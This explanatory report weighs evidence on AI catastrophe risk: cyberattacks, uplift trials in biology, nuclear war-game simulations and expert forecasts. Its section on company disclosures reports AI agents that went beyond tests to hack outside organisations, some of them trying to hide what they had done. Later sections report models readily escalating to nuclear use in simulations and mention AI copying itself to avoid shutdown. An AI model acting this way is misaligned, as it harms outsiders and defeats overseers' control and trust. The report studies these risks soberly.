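By December, Irei was asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Defenders may have handled a real emergency well, or the flaws may never have been easy to exploit. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found them more complicated to exploit than expected, which supports the second explanation. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If those unpatched servers had the same flaws, the lack of mass break-ins suggests that fast patching was not the only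 reason for the mild outcome.

### What AI companies have reported about their own models

In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In 2025 it had disclosed a campaign in which hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

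The report is good evidence that some people want this kind of help, which is one of the steps in the misuse scenarios. Nobody knows whether the blocked users would have succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how much harm they would have done. A company can block only the users it notices on its own service. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran Artex with Chinese models, which were cheap and had few apparent guardrails against this use.

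A second group of incidents began without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Google's models also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, according to Martin's September article. In most of these cases, the models used basic methods to get in.

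The OpenAI case was the most elaborate. According to investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported by ABC11, about 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face; they did it to complete the test.

In all the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, however, people had deliberately removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. The incidents therefore show what a model may do without the usual safeguards, but little about how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also show that a test can harm outsiders. According to Veiga, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that current systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities but could not yet cause a loss of control.

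### Software disasters without advanced AI

Ordinary software has done much more measurable damage than any of these incidents. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that spread by itself and made computers unusable. The attack targeted Ukraine but reached companies around the world within hours.

The shipping company Maersk put its loss from NotPetya at $250 million to $300 million in its annual report for 2017. When the US Department of Justice charged six Russian officers in 2020, it said three victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion. The usual estimate of the worldwide total is $10 billion, a White House figure that the former official Tom Bossert confirmed to Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). That is one-tenth of the financial threshold in the Delphi study.

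NotPetya resembles the AI cyberattack scenario in that many computers shared the same weakness, the software spread faster than people could respond, and the damage went far beyond the target. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network. Maersk recovered partly by luck. Greenberg reports that the only surviving copy of some essential network data was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

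But NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so once defenders understood them, they knew what they had to stop. An AI agent might try something else when its first method failed. NotPetya's victims also had working electricity, banks and telephones while they rebuilt, which victims of an attack on infrastructure might not have.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs that day's flash crash, which involved no attack on computer systems. An investment firm used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

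Share prices plunged within minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' value moments before, and some shares sold for a penny. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. By about 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the sale began, most were back to reasonable levels.

The crash is a small real example of the danger in the military scenario, where automated systems react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. It was survivable because so much of it could be undone. The exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The five-second pause also worked because somebody had built it in advance at a point that all the trades had to pass through.

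In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but repairing the damage was harder. The update had already disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone reported about $380 million in lost revenue. The disabled devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so the damage depended less on the number of computers than on which organisations relied on them.

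The CrowdStrike failure came from a faulty update, with no attacker to look for new victims or interfere with repairs. An attacker with AI could do both, which is a reason to think that AI could make such a disaster worse, but it doesn't tell us how much worse. Even NotPetya, which came from a state's military and used a powerful hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, fell far short of the Delphi study's threshold.

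### What four quiet years prove

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so by the end of November 2026 chatbots had been widely used for four years without an AI catastrophe. This record is evidence about the risk of such a catastrophe, because survivors would remember a disaster that killed a million people. The same reasoning doesn't apply to human extinction, because no one would be left to look back on it.

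The evidence is weak, though, because four years is a short time. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of four quiet years in a row is then:

P(four quiet years) = (1 − *p*)⁴

If *p* were 10%, there would still be a 66% chance of four quiet years. The usual 95% confidence level excludes a value of *p* only if it would make four quiet years less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 53%, so the record excludes only yearly chances above that, which hardly anyone proposes.

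| Quiet years in a row | Yearly chances excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 10% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

The quiet years cannot show whether the yearly chance is high or low. They are consistent with a sceptic's estimate of one in a million. The 53% figure does not mean that the yearly chance is anywhere near that high, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower.

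The record can still change a person's mind slightly. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% in the first case and 96% in the second. After four such years, that person should be about 59% confident in the lower figure, up from 50%.

The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. The models of 2022 could not have carried out the attacks of autumn 2026, so the lack of a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about the danger in 2027. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% over four years, and 10% in the fifth, there would still be about a 96% chance that the first four years passed without one. In December 2026 the NCSC warned that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability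 demands a response*, 2026).

Defenders' use of AI could instead lower the chance, but the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Smaller incidents are more plentiful, but they are a poor basis for predicting a large one. Of the 830 Japanese reports, 18 involved between 1 million and 10 million people and four involved more than 10 million. That pattern can be extended to larger leaks only up to the size of Japan's population. More importantly, even a leak of everyone's data is a different kind of event from a long blackout or an epidemic. The attacks are better evidence about particular steps in the scenarios, such as how quickly an AI agent can break into a neglected system.

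### Earlier scares and the case for calm

Sceptics can point to a much longer record than four years, in which people feared many new technologies and few led to catastrophe. In the 1970s, biologists worried that splicing genes might create dangerous new organisms and paused some of their own experiments. The technique has since produced insulin and vaccines and has caused no known epidemic. Before 2000, many people expected computers to fail when two-digit years rolled over from 99 to 00, but the new year began with only minor problems.

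AI has its own history of such warnings. Veiga notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. A sceptic may reasonably ask why anyone should believe the latest warning more than the earlier ones. That is a good question for anyone who offers a date, but it has less force against Turing, who was writing about machines that nobody had yet built.

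The history of scares supports a low starting estimate, but it has two weaknesses as a reason to dismiss the danger. First, a few feared technologies did lead to catastrophe. Physicists feared what an atomic bomb would do, and in 1945 two atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people. If one feared technology in 20 had led to catastrophe, the record would suggest a chance of about 5% for the next, which is far from negligible. Second, the estimate depends heavily on which technologies are counted.

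Second, some scares ended well because people acted on them. Programmers spent years correcting dates before 2000, and the biologists adopted safety rules before they resumed their experiments. As with the PHP flaws, it is hard to know afterwards how much of that work was necessary. A harmless outcome is therefore equally weak evidence that the precautions were wasted or that they prevented a disaster.

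The NCSC's findings on the attacks of autumn 2026 give the sceptics better support. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that "nearly everything" the agency had seen was preventable with good security practice. The AI agents were exploiting old weaknesses with familiar tools and were noisy enough for defenders to detect. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. On this view, the attacks could force organisations to make repairs they have put off for decades.

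However, preventable attacks still do harm. A free fix for the main flaw behind NotPetya was available three months before the attack, but not everyone had installed it. AI gives defenders less time, since an agent may find in minutes a weakness that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

Help may be scarce when many organisations need it at once. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that by December some security companies were turning clients away because they could not keep up with the attacks, although others in the industry disputed this.

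## Controlled experiments: what AI adds to a person's ability to do harm

Hackers used AI agents in the attacks of autumn 2026, but nobody knows how much the same hackers would have achieved without them. Researchers run uplift trials to answer that kind of question. They recruit people, assign each at random to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare how many in each group succeed.

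Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may also be more determined or better at science, so they might have done better anyway. In a large enough trial, chance spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a big gap in success probably comes from the AI. The group without AI still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so the comparison measures only what AI adds.

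A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is quicker to run on each new model than a controlled experiment. But it usually tests the model alone, so it can measure whether the model knows the answer but not whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a mistake in the reply or manage to carry out the advice.

### The Active Site trial

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research organisation Active Site calls its study the largest and longest in-person trial of AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little or no experience of laboratory biology, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week.

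One group of 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other group, of 77, could use both the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The team registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not switch to a more striking one afterwards.

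The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but each was a separate exercise using harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

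Very few did. Five of the 76 people without models succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who had them (5.2%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, was therefore below 1:

Risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed its direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

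| Task | Difference in success rate with AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
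| RNA quantification | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though the interval for every task includes the possibility of no effect. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. But this is only one significant result among several comparisons, and the team did not correct for multiple testing.

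People with AI models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still favors a modest benefit over none.

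The low success rates also made the trial less sensitive than planned. The team had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and 153 participants would have been enough to detect a gap that large. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a huge effect in this setting, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

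### How models can beat virologists and barely help novices

The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, partly because models had done well on the Virology Capabilities Test earlier in 2025. The test measures how well a model can help with experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors.

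The test is harder than ordinary multiple choice. Each question has several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so guessing rarely works. Experts averaged only 22.2%, even though they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

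Zhang and colleagues gave this test and seven others to novices, in a trial run entirely on computers. On the virology questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31% for experts. Nearly 90% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the companies' safeguards.

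This trial's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The gap is too large to dismiss because so few people took part, but ten people are a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model.

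Other trials also found large gains on written tasks and small or uncertain ones in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including one in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold. Of two laboratory trials from 2025, one with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten found an inconclusive trend in favour of AI.

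One explanation is that users may fail to get correct answers from a model that can produce them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Virologists wrote the virology questions in precise technical language, but a novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, or may believe a wrong answer that an expert would reject.

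Zhang and colleagues also found signs of this, since models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

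Many people took the Active Site result as evidence that "tacit knowledge", biologists' term for know-how that comes from practice, protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans complicate this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of conversations and notebooks from the AI group's work on molecular cloning. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which someone can do on a computer.

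The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 41%, compared with 21% in the original count.

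The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, and we don't know how the others would have done with better advice. Even so, the finding matters for later models, because an AI company can correct bad advice more easily than it can give someone hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

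Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the virology test. The Active Site trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the people with only the internet managed cell culture, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But the very low success rate for completing all three core tasks supports the opposite view.

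As of early December, nobody had published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, so the new evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the human pathogens test, compared with 31% for experts. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had averaged 41.1%. Models have therefore improved at the part of the work they were already good at, but the scores don't measure how much more a novice would now achieve in a laboratory.

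People with training may gain more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a molecular cloning procedure 79-fold. Cloning was the one task on which the Active Site novices did slightly worse with models than without. The two results aren't directly comparable, because making a working procedure more efficient is different from enabling someone to complete it.

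### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

AI could also increase the risk of war if leaders relied on its advice in a crisis. Researchers have explored this by having language models play national leaders in invented conflicts. These simulations show how models choose when they are in charge, but most are not uplift trials because they have no comparison group of people.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models ran fictional countries, choosing actions each turn and giving reasons for them. Several models tended to escalate. The most alarming answers came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave cautiously. It gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for one full nuclear attack. The paper presents such answers as worrying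 examples, but a model without that later training is a poor guide to how the models that governments would buy would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer and fully trained models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, the models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The crises included a dispute that tested an alliance, a race for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

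On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

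All three models readily used nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. They responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A safety test that used only open-ended crises would have missed that willingness.

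Results from a war game may not hold in a real war, because nobody dies in a simulation and a player who destroys a city to win loses nothing. Human players, too, can take risks in a game that they would never take in office. The models may also have been imitating the many novels, films and war games in which crises escalate. Every game in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might have none.

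Comparing models with people answers part of this objection, because both play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the details of the scenario, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). That paper also notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and investigates whether models are more restrained when prompted in other languages. If they are, that would be another sign that a model's caution depends on how the crisis is presented.

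The simulations are therefore reasonable evidence that a government should not assume a language model will be cautious, but very weak evidence about the probability of nuclear war. RAND's researchers concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards kept AI from causing a launch, and no simulation tests those safeguards. A more useful experiment would randomly assign officials to handle a simulated crisis with or without an AI adviser and compare how far each group escalated. This would measure what AI adds to a leader's decisions, as the Active Site trial measured what it adds to novices' work in a laboratory.

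### The limits of uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps with one part of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial did not test whether anyone could join the tasks into a single project, produce a dangerous agent or release it. If AI doubled the chance of success at one step and changed nothing else, it would double the chance that the whole attack succeeded. But the trial does not measure what that chance was to begin with, so doubling it could mean a rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, or from 1 in a million to 2 in a million.

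How much AI adds also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone attackers, who mainly gain information, from organised groups, which can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with so much expertise, yet a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter more than a big improvement to a beginner's efforts. The Active Site trial covered only novices. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, partly because success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new.

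Even for novices, the result could be too low, since people who had spent months learning to use the models might have got more out of them, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. It could also be too high, since the participants had a safe, well-stocked laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing.

A null result also goes out of date as quickly as the models tested. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and the paper came out six months after it ended. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still accurate. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing some leading biology benchmarks. METR says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

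Detecting modest effects would take much larger trials. If AI doubled the success rate on the three core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions and the statistical standards that Hong and colleagues used in their planning. Such a trial would need more than four times as many people as Active Site recruited, and the models it tested would probably be out of date before anyone could publish the results.

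## Expert forecasts and risk models: the numbers people give

Uplift trials measure single steps towards a catastrophe, and nobody can run a trial of a whole one. To estimate the overall probability, researchers have either asked people for their best estimates or broken the path into parts, estimated the probability of each and multiplied. Their estimates for the years to 2030 range from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions they asked.

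### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It recruited 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and argued with one another in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

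Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports each group's median (middle) forecast. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
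| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. The catastrophe figures include extinction, since it would also kill more than 10% of humanity. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, about 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Like RAND's researchers, several teams doubted extinction partly because millions of people live in remote places. The teams also argued that an AI system would gain little from using resources to kill them.

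The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. They may have thought that AI received too little attention for the size of the risk, a judgement that depends on existing spending as much as on the risk itself.

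Forecasting tournaments normally score people once the outcome is known, which is impractical for a question about 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers instead asked each person to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The people who did best at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts.

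But that top fifth was only five people, and the method rewards knowledge of other forecasters, which may have little to do with knowledge of AI. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as a leading danger, and people already worried about such risks may have been more willing to spend months on a tournament about them.

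The way the organisers asked for probabilities may also have affected the answers. In their separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the format probably affects them less, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.

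Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when forecasting events too far off for them to be proved wrong soon.

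### How the tournament's forecasts of AI progress have fared

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The AI experts had put the probability of this at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

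Language models also did better than expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, so the results don't show that the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe deserve more trust. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Individual experts and superforecasters also did not beat simple forecasts that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue.

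The error about speed also explains only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that, by 2070, cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even when both groups assumed the same rapid progress, the experts' estimate was six times as high. They disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do or how people would respond.

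In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the source of this disagreement. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

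The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an independent evaluator that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human life very unhappy. This suggests that people who disagree sharply about extinction this century may agree that AI could eventually do enormous harm. But the question covered a much longer period as well as more kinds of harm, so the forecasts may be closer because of the extra nine centuries. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main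 force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected it by 2450.

Low numbers did not make the sceptics indifferent. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The Delphi study of 2025 and 2026

The Delphi panel gave much higher figures for a much shorter period. Saeri and colleagues surveyed its 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts made each forecast twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific safeguards by 2030, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

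The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With safeguards, every figure fell, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

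These figures are far above the tournament's 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, partly because the Delphi threshold was much lower. A financial loss of more than $100 billion could meet it without any deaths. If an expert added up losses over the whole period, fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. A 10% forecast for such a risk would then describe gradual economic losses, which are serious but not what most people picture as "catastrophic".

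The Delphi percentages are also higher because they are means, while the tournament's are medians. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40%, their median is 2%, but the 40% answer raises their mean to 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the extremes, where the choice between a mean and a median matters.

A third influence on the estimates is who answered. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists in a risk tend to take it seriously, which may be why they chose to study it. Some participants had nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than AI experts in general, and that in earlier research experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than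 superforecasters did.

The panel's figures do not add up to a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because nobody asked for one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophic outcome would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks are far from independent. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A race between companies could make several of the other risks worse at once. At the other extreme, if the catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published answers are consistent with any probability from that figure upwards, so reporting them as a forecast of near-certain disaster would go well beyond what the experts said.

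The drop between the two sets of forecasts may be more informative than either set alone, since each expert used the same idea of catastrophe in both. The figure fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers. The panel evidently thought that fairly ordinary measures could prevent much of the danger. However, the team described those measures in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a modest reporting rule and another a strict licensing system.

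### Two surveys about biological risk

Asking about one specific event removes some of these ambiguities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. A financial loss would not count. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI models gained various abilities.

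The median expert gave a probability of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year assuming a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, these rates, if constant, would amount to chances of about 3% and 14%.

Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now five times what they had thought.

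There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. Someone who imagines a model passing a hard test ahead of schedule may also assume that it has gained many other abilities. When a real model passes, people can see what else it can and cannot do. In the later Active Site trial, models that did very well on virology questions gave novices no clear advantage in completing the main laboratory tasks.

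The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' protections and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the lower estimate also assumed that companies kept the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections. That condition is hard to meet when the hackers of 2026 were already using cheap, freely available models.

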